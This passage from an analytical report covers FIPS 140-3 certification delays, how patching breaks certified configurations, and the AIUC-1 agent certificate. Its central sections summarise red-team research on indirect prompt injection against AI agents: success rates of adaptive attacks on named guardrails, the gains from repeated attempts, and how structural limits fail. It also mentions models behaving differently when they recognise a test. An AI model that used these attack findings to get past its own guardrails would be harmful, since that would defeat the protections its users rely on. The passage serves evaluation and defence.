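A profile for the classifier that reads the assistant's incoming email could require it to block every prompt injection, but testing could never prove that it does, even though a single successful attack would show that it doesn't. A requirement to block 99% of a published list would be easy to test, but a vendor could train the classifier on the list. A requirement to block 95% of new attacks would avoid that problem, but the result would depend on who wrote the attacks and how long they spent on them. Any of these requirements would also need a limit on false positives, because otherwise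 a classifier could pass by blocking all email.

Patel leaves open both what a requirement for a classifier should assert and how a laboratory would test it.

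## The FIPS 140-3 queue and the retirement of FIPS 140-2

Even a well-designed test is of limited use if the certificate arrives after the vendor has replaced the version it covers. The switch from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 shows how long certification can take. NIST publishes lists of the modules in the process, and the sec-certs project keeps daily copies of them, so outsiders can track how many modules are waiting and for how long.

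### From the first submissions to the deadline

The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the standard made few major changes to the technical requirements, and the changes were mostly procedural. FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, so NIST had to rewrite its manuals, guidance and examinations for testers to match.

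The validation programme accepted the first FIPS 140-3 submissions on 22 September 2020. A year later it stopped taking new products under FIPS 140-2, except from vendors that already had a contract with a laboratory, and it ended that exception on 1 April 2022. Existing FIPS 140-2 certificates could stay active until 21 September 2026 at the latest. The programme would then move them all to its historical list. Agencies could keep modules on that list in existing systems but not put them into new ones.

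From April 2022, a vendor with a new module could apply only under FIPS 140-3. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that only 19 modules had completed FIPS 140-3 validation by early 2024. The government's part of the process took 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024, compared with about 400 days for the remaining FIPS 140-2 submissions.

### The interim certificates of 2024

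In February 2024 the programme announced a shortcut for modules that laboratories had submitted before 1 January 2024. Vendors could ask for an interim certificate, valid for two years instead of five. The programme began processing these requests in June. Corsec described the programme's approach to the laboratories' reports as "trust but verify", and warned vendors that agencies might not accept the interim certificates.

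atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) is frank about the cost. It attributes "reduced assurance" to "decreased rigor in reviewing the submitted modules". atsec's own reports got the lighter review, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this.

Opinions differ on whether the shortcut worked. atsec wrote in late 2024 that the queue was much improved, but Lawlor (2025) concluded that the measures had not significantly shortened the wait, in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, slides from the laboratory Lightship Security. Both may be right, since clearing out the oldest submissions did little to help vendors that applied the following year. Lawlor estimated that a simple software module needed two to four months of testing and then spent 13 to 15 months in the queue.

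He also counted 236 modules under review in September 2025, about 15 people in the whole programme, and seven certificates issued in August and September. At that rate, clearing the list would have taken more than five years. The programme told laboratories that it would speed up the process with "focused reviews" of some modules, such as level 1 software, and that it aimed to eliminate the queue by mid-2026.

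One Intel module joined the Modules in Process list in June 2025 and stayed there for 341 days. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, it spent the first 250 days waiting for its review to start.

### The queue before and after the deadline

The most quoted figures from just before the deadline come from FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Its help page (FedRAMP, 2026) lists 285 modules in active review and 234 in laboratory testing as of July 2026. It gives the total as 521, although the two figures add up to 519.

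The total is probably a slip, because both parts roughly agree with NIST's lists. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 272 modules under review on 10 July, when the number was falling fast, so 285 is plausible for the start of the month. For laboratory testing, sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026) shows 231 modules on 1 May, and NIST's *IUT List* (2026) still had 226 on 28 November. But adding the two lists may count some products twice. In November the Commvault Crypto Library and several other names appeared on both, although the entries could be for different versions.

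The later counts in the next table come from sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process* and, for the end of November, from NIST's list of modules in process.

| Date | Modules under review | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
| 10 July 2026 | 272 | sec-certs |
| 24 July 2026 | 244 | sec-certs |
| 22 August 2026 | 196 | sec-certs |
| 10 September 2026 | 198 | sec-certs |
| 30 November 2026 | 181 | NIST |

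The list shrank by more than a quarter in the six weeks after 10 July, and certificate numbers show the same rush. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of the atsec laboratory's own certificates, dates number 5445 to 28 July and number 5470 to 6 August. If NIST numbers its certificates consecutively, it issued 25 in nine days. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) lists a November certificate numbered 5601, which gives an average of about eight a week since early August. That was slower than in July, but far faster than the seven certificates in two months that Lawlor had counted a year earlier.

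The remaining queue was also smaller than the total of 181 modules. Of the 172 whose status NIST lists, only 13 were waiting for a review to start, while 69 were under review and 52 were waiting for the laboratory to answer the reviewers' comments. The programme had therefore nearly met its goal of eliminating the queue, though a few months late. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from looking at each module less closely. If the focused reviews skipped checks that used to find faults, the effect may not show for years.

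### What vendors and agencies did

Some vendors were certified shortly before the deadline. On 10 July, Apricorn's Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted storage device, was still waiting for its review. Apricorn (2026) announced the certificate on 10 September, 11 days before the last day agencies could use FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems.

Others missed the deadline. Microsoft's cryptographic library for Windows 11 version 24H2 joined the list of modules in laboratory testing in April 2025 and was still there at the end of November. A few entries date from March 2024. NIST calls the list a marketing service for vendors and does not know when a laboratory will submit its report, so some of the oldest projects may have stalled. Firewall software from Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet reached the review list only in November, though both companies may hold certificates for other versions.

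FIPS 140-2 modules were no weaker on 22 September than on the day before, and NIST had told agencies to keep using the ones they had until replacements became available. The deadline therefore did not force agencies to switch off working systems, but it did restrict what they could put into new ones.

FedRAMP let cloud providers move to a module with a FIPS 140-3 certificate, stay on the historical module, or move early to a FIPS 140-3 module that was still in the queue. A provider that chose either of the last two options had to record it as an open vulnerability, even if nobody knew of a flaw in the software. FedRAMP added that it "cannot and will not help you make a decision here". Little public evidence so far shows which option most providers chose.

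The delay mattered most to buyers who wanted protection against quantum computers. OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many products use, added two algorithms for this purpose in April 2025. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA signs data. Hurst points out that OpenSSL's FIPS certificate for the new version came only in November 2026, about 19 months later. Of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records he had collected by December, 23 covered either algorithm.

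A certificate for OpenSSL does not immediately help someone who bought a finished product that uses it. Hurst explains that the manufacturer may have built its own copy of the library into the program, and updating OpenSSL on the computer does not update that copy. The customer has to wait for the manufacturer to test and release an update that uses the certified version.

### The patching dilemma

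A customer who installs a patch for a security flaw is no longer running the certified version. Patel writes that groups of certified devices end up split between patched devices that no longer conform and conformant ones that still have the flaw.

In January 2025, FedRAMP published its *Policy for Cryptographic Module Selection and Use* (FedRAMP, 2025), which distinguishes two ways for cloud services to receive updates. An update stream contains the latest fixes whether or not they have been validated, while a validated module stream contains only validated versions, even when newer fixes exist. FedRAMP generally prefers the update stream, on the grounds that a known vulnerability can be a bigger risk than the loss of validation.

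The policy does not let providers abandon validation. A provider must say which stream it uses by default. If it uses an update stream, it must keep evidence that each new major version was submitted to the validation programme within six months of release. If an update would remove a newly discovered vulnerability, the provider must install it promptly where feasible, whether or not the update has been validated.

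There is a reasonable case for keeping the validated version. Most of the modules tested in 2011 had security flaws, so code that no laboratory has tested may well contain mistakes. This evidence applies less strongly to patches, because the 2011 tests covered whole modules and a patch usually changes a small part of code that a laboratory has already examined. FedRAMP also allows exceptions, such as when the provider has already blocked a flaw by other means, and keeping the validated version may then be the safer choice.

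Until 2025, users of Bouncy Castle, a widely used set of encryption libraries for Java and C#, had to wait for a new validated release to get a security fix if they wanted to stay on a validated version. In August 2025 Bouncy Castle (2025) cited the FedRAMP policy and opened an update stream, starting with version 2.1.1 of its Java module, so that users could install fixes as soon as they were available. It continued to send releases to its laboratory for validation. On 30 November 2026, NIST's review list still had two entries for the Java module, without version numbers.

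Bouncy Castle told users that patched versions would not break compliance "as long as the cryptographic functions remain unchanged". FedRAMP's policy is usually to prefer the update even when the fix changes validated functions. Canonical's *The role of FIPS 140-3 in the latest FedRAMP guidance* describes a similar arrangement for Ubuntu, in which Canonical supplies security fixes for its certified modules.

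FedRAMP's newer rules keep the principle but narrow it. *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) requires services in FedRAMP's strictest class to use modules with an active validation, or update streams of such modules. An update stream of a FIPS 140-2 module now on the historical list presumably wouldn't qualify. In October 2026 FedRAMP also clarified that the exception doesn't cover new algorithms that arrive in an update. A provider could therefore have patched OpenSSL without waiting for NIST, but could not have counted ML-KEM as validated until the certificate was issued.

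### Attempts to keep certificates up to date

Ware's task force had asked for recertification after every change. The Orange Book programme later added a Rating Maintenance Phase, in which government-trained vendor staff analysed each change and reported on it, so that a new version could keep the old rating without a full evaluation. The phase can't have covered many products at first, since the programme completed few evaluations.

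Common Criteria has a similar procedure, called assurance continuity, which can extend a certificate to cover a minor update. Patel objects that certification bodies process these requests much more slowly than attackers exploit a published flaw, though he gives no figures for the delay. He also points out that a product can leave its evaluated configuration without any update, for example when an administrator turns on an old cipher suite for one customer and forgets to turn it off. He recommends that vendors state which updates preserve the evaluated configuration and add a command that shows the administrator whether the device is still in it.

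Automation has worked best for the known-answer tests of individual algorithms. A vendor can connect its build system to NIST's test server and repeat the tests for every release. However, this speeds up only one stage. Geomys, a company that maintains the cryptographic module for the Go programming language, had finished all algorithm and functional testing of version 1.26.0 by February 2026. It still could not submit the module because it was waiting for a separate certificate for the source of random numbers.

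Version 1.0.0 of the Go module took so long that Geomys had to amend it while it was still in the queue. According to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026), it had its certificate by early May, when version 1.26.0 was already in the queue. The wait for 1.26.0 was shorter, probably about six months, since Hurst lists a November certificate for a Go module with ML-DSA, which that version had introduced.

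Repeating the known-answer tests for each release is useful and takes little work, but it would not have caught the mistake in Juniper's firewalls, which never used the algorithm that had passed the tests.

NIST has been trying to automate the second stage, the validation of whole modules, since at least June 2023, when it released a preliminary guide. A NIST status report describes the existing process as "heavily manual" and unable to keep up with the technology industry. A demonstration server was running by May 2025, but that October Lawlor still described the project as a pilot. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) lists an "adoption roadmap" among the talks for an April 2026 conference, so the system was evidently not yet in general use.

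Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe the project's goal as tools that would let organisations test their own cryptographic products and report the results directly to NIST. This would remove much of the delay, but it could also weaken a safeguard by giving vendors more control over the evidence. A server can limit cheating on algorithm tests by sending fresh inputs and checking the answers. It's harder to see how the server could check whether a sticker shows signs of tampering, or whether a vendor has run the tests on the product it sells.

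### The surge in vulnerabilities in 2026

Slow certification does more harm when vendors release many patches. In 2026 they released far more than before, largely because AI systems had become good at finding flaws. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and that the company credits language models for the volume. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports over 100,000 flaws across all software by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

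Attackers exploit only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's figure has stayed near 1.4% while the number of flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, to about 1,400 so far in 2026. Customers often cannot tell in advance which flaws attackers will exploit. Attackers can find flaws with the same tools vendors use, and can also study a patch to learn what it fixes.

The surge affects the two schemes differently. FIPS 140 covers only the cryptographic module, so most of Microsoft's October patches probably did not change its validated modules. A Common Criteria certificate for an operating system or firewall covers only one version of the entire product, so almost any patch leaves the customer running an uncertified version. If the vendor patches every month and the certification body takes more than a month to approve an update, a customer who installs every patch will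 never be running the certified version.

### How quickly an agent changes

An agent can change even faster than this. The company with the office assistant might edit the assistant's instructions every week, connect new tools when departments ask for them, and switch models every three months. Over the 19 months that OpenSSL waited for its certificate, the assistant would go through about 80 sets of instructions and six models. A certificate issued then for the original combination would describe an assistant that nobody had used for more than a year.

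Removing the queue would not be enough, because laboratory testing alone, at Lawlor's figure of two to four months for a simple software module, would take up most or all of the three months before the next model arrived. AIUC-1 calls for quarterly retests, which is fast by FIPS 140 standards, but instructions that change weekly would still change about a dozen times between tests.

FedRAMP's answer to the patching dilemma suits some guardrails better than others. It relies on a patched module being mostly the same code that the laboratory tested. This is true of a rule that blocks attachments to unknown addresses, and a vendor could automatically rerun the tests for such a rule after every change, much as Geomys can for its algorithms. But after a vendor retrains a classifier, or the company replaces the model behind the assistant, the old test results are weak evidence about the new combination,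 however small the update looks.

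## Guardrail tests against attackers who adapt

A guardrail's test results can go out of date even if nobody changes the guardrail, because attackers change their attacks. Since January 2025, researchers have run experiments comparing how agents and guardrails do against known attacks and against attackers who see the outcome and try again. Filters that stopped nearly all the known attacks often let through many of the new ones. Guardrails that limit the agent's actions have held up better, although fewer people have attacked them.

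### Known and new attacks on the same agent

Most of these experiments use AgentDojo, a free test environment from ETH Zurich. The agent gets an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, and encounters an indirect prompt injection while working on it. AgentDojo comes with a fixed set of attacks that anyone can download.

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted hijacking. The strongest of AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using a random sample of office tasks, and the strongest succeeded in 81% of cases on other office tasks they had set aside. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel,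 banking and chat environments, so attackers may not need to know much about the company they target. CAISI was not testing a separate guardrail, so these figures measure the model's own resistance.

CAISI also tried each attack 25 times on five harmful tasks. The repeated attempts raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. Someone who can email the office assistant every day can make those extra attempts with little effort.

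Repeated attempts also helped attackers against a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks in coding tasks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the model resisted some attacks much better than others.

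### Twelve published guardrails

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 published guardrails, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, achieved success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

The next table gives their results for seven guardrails around Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attack figures come from 80 AgentDojo cases, with up to 800 automated attempts per case. Spotlighting adds markers to what the agent reads, and prompt sandwiching adds reminders. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. The other four are classifiers.

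| Guardrail | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of known attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

Successful attacks rarely needed all 800 attempts. The median was 13 with no guardrail and between 14 and 46 with one.

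Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the automated attacker had a single run. But it suggests that a guardrail that survives an automated attack may still fail against a person.

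The automated attacker had advantages that a stranger with an email account would lack, such as access to the classifier's confidence score for whether each attempt was malicious. Nasr and colleagues chose a strong attacker because they wanted to know whether a guardrail works at all, not how hard it is to beat. Such access is also realistic for some products, since anyone can download PIGuard or PromptGuard and practise on a private copy.

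### Results from 2026

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, not which guardrail it faced or what the user had asked for. It had six rounds to revise each attack. *AutoDojo* tested ten guardrails with five models on 389 AgentDojo cases. The table shows results for four of the guardrails when used with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. DRIFT keeps the agent to a plan based on the user's request, and the other three are filters.

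| Guardrail | Success of known attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The attacker succeeded against PIGuard in 26.0% of cases after two rounds of revision and in 30.8% after twelve. PIGuard still helped, because the same attacker succeeded in 52.4% of cases when the agent had no guardrail. On a second set of 560 cases, the attacker's success rate against PIGuard rose from 6.6% to 14.8%.

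The success rate of attacks against PIGuard varied widely with the model and the attacker. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 4.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.2% with DeepSeek-v4-Pro and 28.0% with GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues' stronger attacker succeeded 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The known attack had a 0% success rate in all four cases, so buyers could not have seen these differences from a certificate that reported only that result.

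*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that attacks had low success rates against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign (a model trained to ignore planted instructions) on 420 fixed cases, but that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50%. The size of that gap is hard to interpret because the adaptive tests used only 40 cases, which the researchers had picked from those where the model was vulnerable.

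Adapting an attack does not always help the attacker. *AgentCanary* (2026) compares fixed direct prompt injections with versions that a program kept refining. Most models did worse against the refined versions, but some became more cautious.

### Separating the guardrail from the model

A low attack success rate may be due entirely to the model inside the agent rather than the guardrail. When Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini, the known attack failed in every case, with or without a guardrail. Ma and colleagues' known attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases against an unprotected agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. A vendor could put a guardrail that does nothing around either model and report a nearly perfect score.

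The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini alone. Adding PromptGuard left that rate unchanged, while adding PIGuard lowered it to 49%. A useful test therefore has to report results for the same agent with and without the guardrail.

A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual, in which case the guardrail gets credit for stopping attacks that the model ignored on its own. Testers may find this hard to spot, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A rule that blocks attachments to unknown addresses works the same way in a test as in real use, and a small classifier presumably does too, so a tester can avoid the problem by checking the guardrail's own decisions. For the office assistant, the tester could replace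 the model with a simple program that always tries to send the payroll file, and see whether the guardrail stops it.

### False positives and lost work

Some of the filters with the best scores on known attacks also kept the agent from completing many ordinary tasks, because they removed harmless text that it needed. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, adding PIGuard or Protect AI to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Ma and colleagues found that the same two filters reduced this share by between a quarter and a half on every model. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, for example, PIGuard lowered it from 89.5% to 54.4%.

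Lost tasks are not quite the same as false positives, because a filter may wrongly delete a sentence the task doesn't need, or may ruin a long task with one wrong deletion even if it judges everything else correctly. Ma and colleagues also had the classifiers judge every sentence separately and deleted any that were flagged, which gives a classifier many chances to make a mistake in a single document. A vendor might get better results by tuning its product to the customer's data.

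*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) measures this more directly, testing ten downloadable classifiers on 510 harmless prompts and 935 harmful ones. One version of LlamaGuard allowed 99.4% of the harmless prompts but blocked only 4.5% of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, allowed 91.2% of the harmless prompts and blocked 82.0% of the harmful ones. If the office assistant's classifier wrongly blocked 9% of honest emails, an employee who receives 50 a day would lose four or five of them.

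### New prompts without an adaptive attacker

Young also compared the classifiers' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 that he had written for the study. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while that of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%. Nobody revised the new prompts after seeing how the classifiers responded, so the comparison shows how well a classifier handles unfamiliar prompts, but not how well it resists an attacker who adapts. The prompts were harmful requests to a chatbot, not instructions planted in an agent's email.

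The size of the drop is misleading for some classifiers. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a classifier that allows almost everything scores much better on the public set even if it is equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. Young's totals make it possible to correct for this. The score of Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it caught about 21% or 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so it may not have got worse. Qwen3Guard's drop was real, because it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

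The new prompts also often gave a plausible professional reason for the request, whereas many of the public ones asked openly for something harmful, such as malware. In one new prompt, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. An honest vendor might ask the same question, and a classifier given only that message has little evidence for telling the two apart. Qwen3Guard may have failed because the new prompts were harder, whether or not it had been trained on the public ones.

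### Why scores fall on new attacks

A guardrail may perform better on a known test than against new attacks for three common reasons. The developer may have trained it on the test cases, which researchers call contamination. The developer may also have tried many designs and kept the one with the best test score, which favours designs that happen to suit those cases, even if none was trained on them. Or attackers may have found cases that the test didn't sample.

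Contamination can happen by accident. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French language models, mixed 35 documents of test material into a large collection of web pages and ranked everything with four of the quality filters that developers use to choose training text. The filters that made training most efficient also tended to rank the test material higher. A developer who uses such a filter may therefore include published test questions in the training text. The experiment concerned general language models, but many guardrail classifiers start out as such models.

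Testers can tell the explanations apart by giving the same guardrail three tests. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of the known attacks, 90% of fresh attacks that the testers wrote by the same method, and 60% of attacks from someone who adapts. The fresh attacks are no harder than the known ones, so apart from chance, the 9-point drop comes from contamination or from choosing designs by their score. The further 30-point drop comes from the attacker's search. To divide up the 9 points, an investigator could retrain the classifier without the test cases and see whether its score on the known attacks falls, or ask how many designs the developer tried.

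None of these studies gave the same guardrail all three tests, but they provide some evidence for each explanation. The evidence that attackers find unsampled cases is the strongest. The attack success rate rose from 28% to 99% against spotlighting, from 21% to 95% against prompt sandwiching, and from 30% to 100% against the agent with no guardrail. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching have no trained parts, so training on the test could have caused these increases only if it happened in the underlying model, Gemini, which evidently had not learned to resist the known attack very well.

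Young says that his results cannot prove contamination. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a cleaner experiment on what a classifier learns from its training data. The researchers removed four randomly chosen topics from that data and tested the classifier on them. On three of the topics, it did about as well as a version trained on all the data. On the fourth, copyright violations, its accuracy fell to 62.2%. A classifier can therefore learn something more general than a list of forbidden topics. However, all the prompts came from one dataset and were probably similar in style, so the test was much easier than facing an attacker who rewords everything.

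There is less evidence about whether developers choose designs by their test scores. Of the nine classifiers Young compared, Qwen3Guard ranked first on the public prompts but fifth on the new ones. This drop would be expected if developers had selected designs to suit the public collections, but contamination or harder prompts could also explain it. These studies don't include evidence that could settle the question, such as a record of the designs that developers tried and rejected.

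These problems need different remedies. A hidden test set, which the vendor does not see before the evaluation, prevents the vendor from training on the test cases and makes it harder to choose a design that suits them. But a hidden set of ordinary attacks can miss the same weaknesses as a published one, and only testers who adapt their attacks to the guardrail are likely to find those.

### Filters and limits on the agent's actions

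Filters have to recognise an attack, and an attacker can disguise it. Structural limits restrict what an agent may do, regardless of what it reads. Progent, for example, has a language model list the permitted tool calls based on the user's request, and ordinary software then checks each call against the list. CaMeL isolates the model that reads outside content by giving it no access to tools. Another model turns the user's request into a program without seeing that content, and software checks where each piece of data came from before it allows an action.

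Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker succeeded against Progent in 7.7% of cases with GPT-4o-mini, no more often than the known attack. Progent differed most from filters when the user let outside content decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. In such cases, attacks got past the three strongest filters 46% to 54% of the time, but succeeded at most 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT and a guardrail called ROPE. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 24 cases across four user tasks. Filters have trouble telling a malicious instruction on a to-do list from the instructions the user sent the agent to find. Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading tools for a task like this, so the wording of the instruction makes no difference.

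Narisetty and colleagues, a company research team, tested Progent separately with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Over three runs, Progent reduced the average success rate of the known attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The one adaptive attack they tried succeeded 2.6% of the time. They describe this as a single small data point, since the attack was handwritten and a stronger one might have worked. Ma and colleagues had also attacked Progent, although *guardscope* (2026) calls Narisetty and colleagues' test the only published adaptive test of this type of guardrail.

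Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their experiments. In most of their scenarios, an agent built this way would have settled its plan before reading the planted text, so the attack would have been bound to fail. Settling the plan first gives stronger assurance than any test score, but it works only for tasks the agent can plan in advance.

These guardrails lose the most ordinary work on tasks that cannot be planned in advance. Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed on AgentDojo by at most 7 percentage points. On the second set, which has more open-ended tasks, both models completed under 7% of ordinary tasks with Progent, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without it. CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, but Ma and colleagues found that it lost more ordinary work than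 any other guardrail on four of their five models. ROPE did better, losing at most 7 points on AgentDojo and avoiding large losses on the second set. However, Ma is also the ROPE paper's lead author, so an independent test would be more convincing.

A defense can also check the agent's output instead of judging what the agent reads. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups in which a model had to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each revealed every secret. The one set-up that did not fail used ordinary software to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This check was probably easier than filtering an office assistant's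 outgoing messages would be, because software can find a known password much more reliably than a salary described in words.

Structural limits also fail when the rules permit the harmful action. If an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice, the account number has to come from the invoice, and a forged invoice will contain the forger's number. A rule that rejects every account number from outside would stop the fraud, but it would also stop most legitimate payments. *guardscope* lists several published attacks in which the agent stays within its authority and still does harm. CaMeL's developers showed that information could leak from their system through side channels. Narisetty and colleagues add that most of these designs trust whatever the user types, so an employee who pastes in text from a stranger's email can give the stranger's instructions the employee's authority.

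Some of these guardrails also contain a language model. DRIFT uses one at run time to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack more than doubled the attack success rate against DRIFT on three models, though never to more than 9%. Progent's software check is predictable, but a language model writes and updates the rules that the check enforces. A laboratory could test the check with a published list of forbidden calls, much as Common Criteria laboratories test cipher suites, but it would need adaptive attacks to find out whether an attacker can get the model to write a bad rule.

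## AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents

An AI agent has to go through adversarial tests to earn an AIUC-1 certificate, and again every three months after that. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, launched the certificate in 2025. AIUC publishes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents that pass.

AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani was previously chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in its guide *AIUC-1 Explained* that more than 100 security executives from large companies gave input on the standard, and that Microsoft, Cisco and others gave technical advice. AIUC has raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026).

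### What the standard asks for

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 requirements in six domains. It appears in full in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the international financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Of these, outside tests | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Limit the agent's access to data |
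| Security | 10 | 1 | Filter inputs in real time |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Prevent harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Log the agent's activity |
| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

The six outside tests cover prompt injection and similar attacks, harmful outputs, outputs beyond the agent's intended scope, other risks specific to the customer, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and tool calls. The other 45 requirements are mostly about safeguards, policies and records.

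AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without authority. The vendor shows that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits the number or value of transactions, and records every tool call. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data. A report sets out the pass criteria, the findings, the repairs and the retest. The process combines a conformance test of the rules with an attempt to cause the harm they are supposed to prevent.

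For each requirement, the standard lists steps that vendors should take and steps that are optional. Vendors should restrict the agent to approved tools and check the details of each call. The optional steps include requiring human approval before sensitive actions and running the agent's code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage the code can do. Some entire requirements are also optional, including the one for letting users pause or stop the agent. The office assistant could therefore be certified even if it can email files to outsiders without anyone's approval.

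### How an agent gets certified

Schellman was the first audit firm that AIUC accredited. In a June 2026 article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Schellman describes a certification process that takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first chooses which agents to submit, typically starting with the riskiest. AIUC's staff help the vendor find and fix gaps, and AIUC then runs the technical tests. An outside auditor examines the vendor's controls, and AIUC reviews the material and issues a certificate valid for 12 months. The process is much faster than FIPS 140-3 certification, which took well over a year in 2025 even for a simple software module.

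Mindgard writes that the automated tests draw on more than 5,000 scenarios, many of them variants of the same attack, and that human testers add multi-step attacks. The software company UiPath gave a figure of "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" for its own certification, according to AI Era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki. The set of scenarios may have grown since then, or AIUC may select those that fit each product.

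Certified products include ElevenLabs' voice agents, UiPath's automation software, Intercom's customer service agent Fin, and Fieldguide's agents for accounting firms. ElevenLabs and UiPath also contributed to the standard, much as vendors help write protection profiles.

### What the public can learn about Fieldguide's certificate

The Cloud Security Alliance, which also contributed to AIUC-1, keeps a public registry of certified products. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* describes the company's business and explains AIUC-1 in general terms, but these descriptions include no model version, list of tools or test results.

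Fieldguide adds that its certificate is specific to audit and advisory work, and that the tests imitated the client documents and procedures its agents handle. This is sensible, since an attack hidden in a client's invoice is a more realistic threat to an auditor's agent than a generic jailbreak. But an outsider still cannot tell which model the agents used, what tools they had or how many attacks succeeded. By contrast, anyone can look up which version of the GoSilent firewall was certified and what the evaluation left out.

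Buyers may be able to get more information from the vendor. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a certified company receives a certificate, a badge and an audit report with the evaluation results. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that the evidence for a high-risk agent might include the model version, prompts, tools, permissions, test methods, results and limitations. The public record contains much less than this, but a careful buyer has a good basis for a decision if the audit reports contain all of it.

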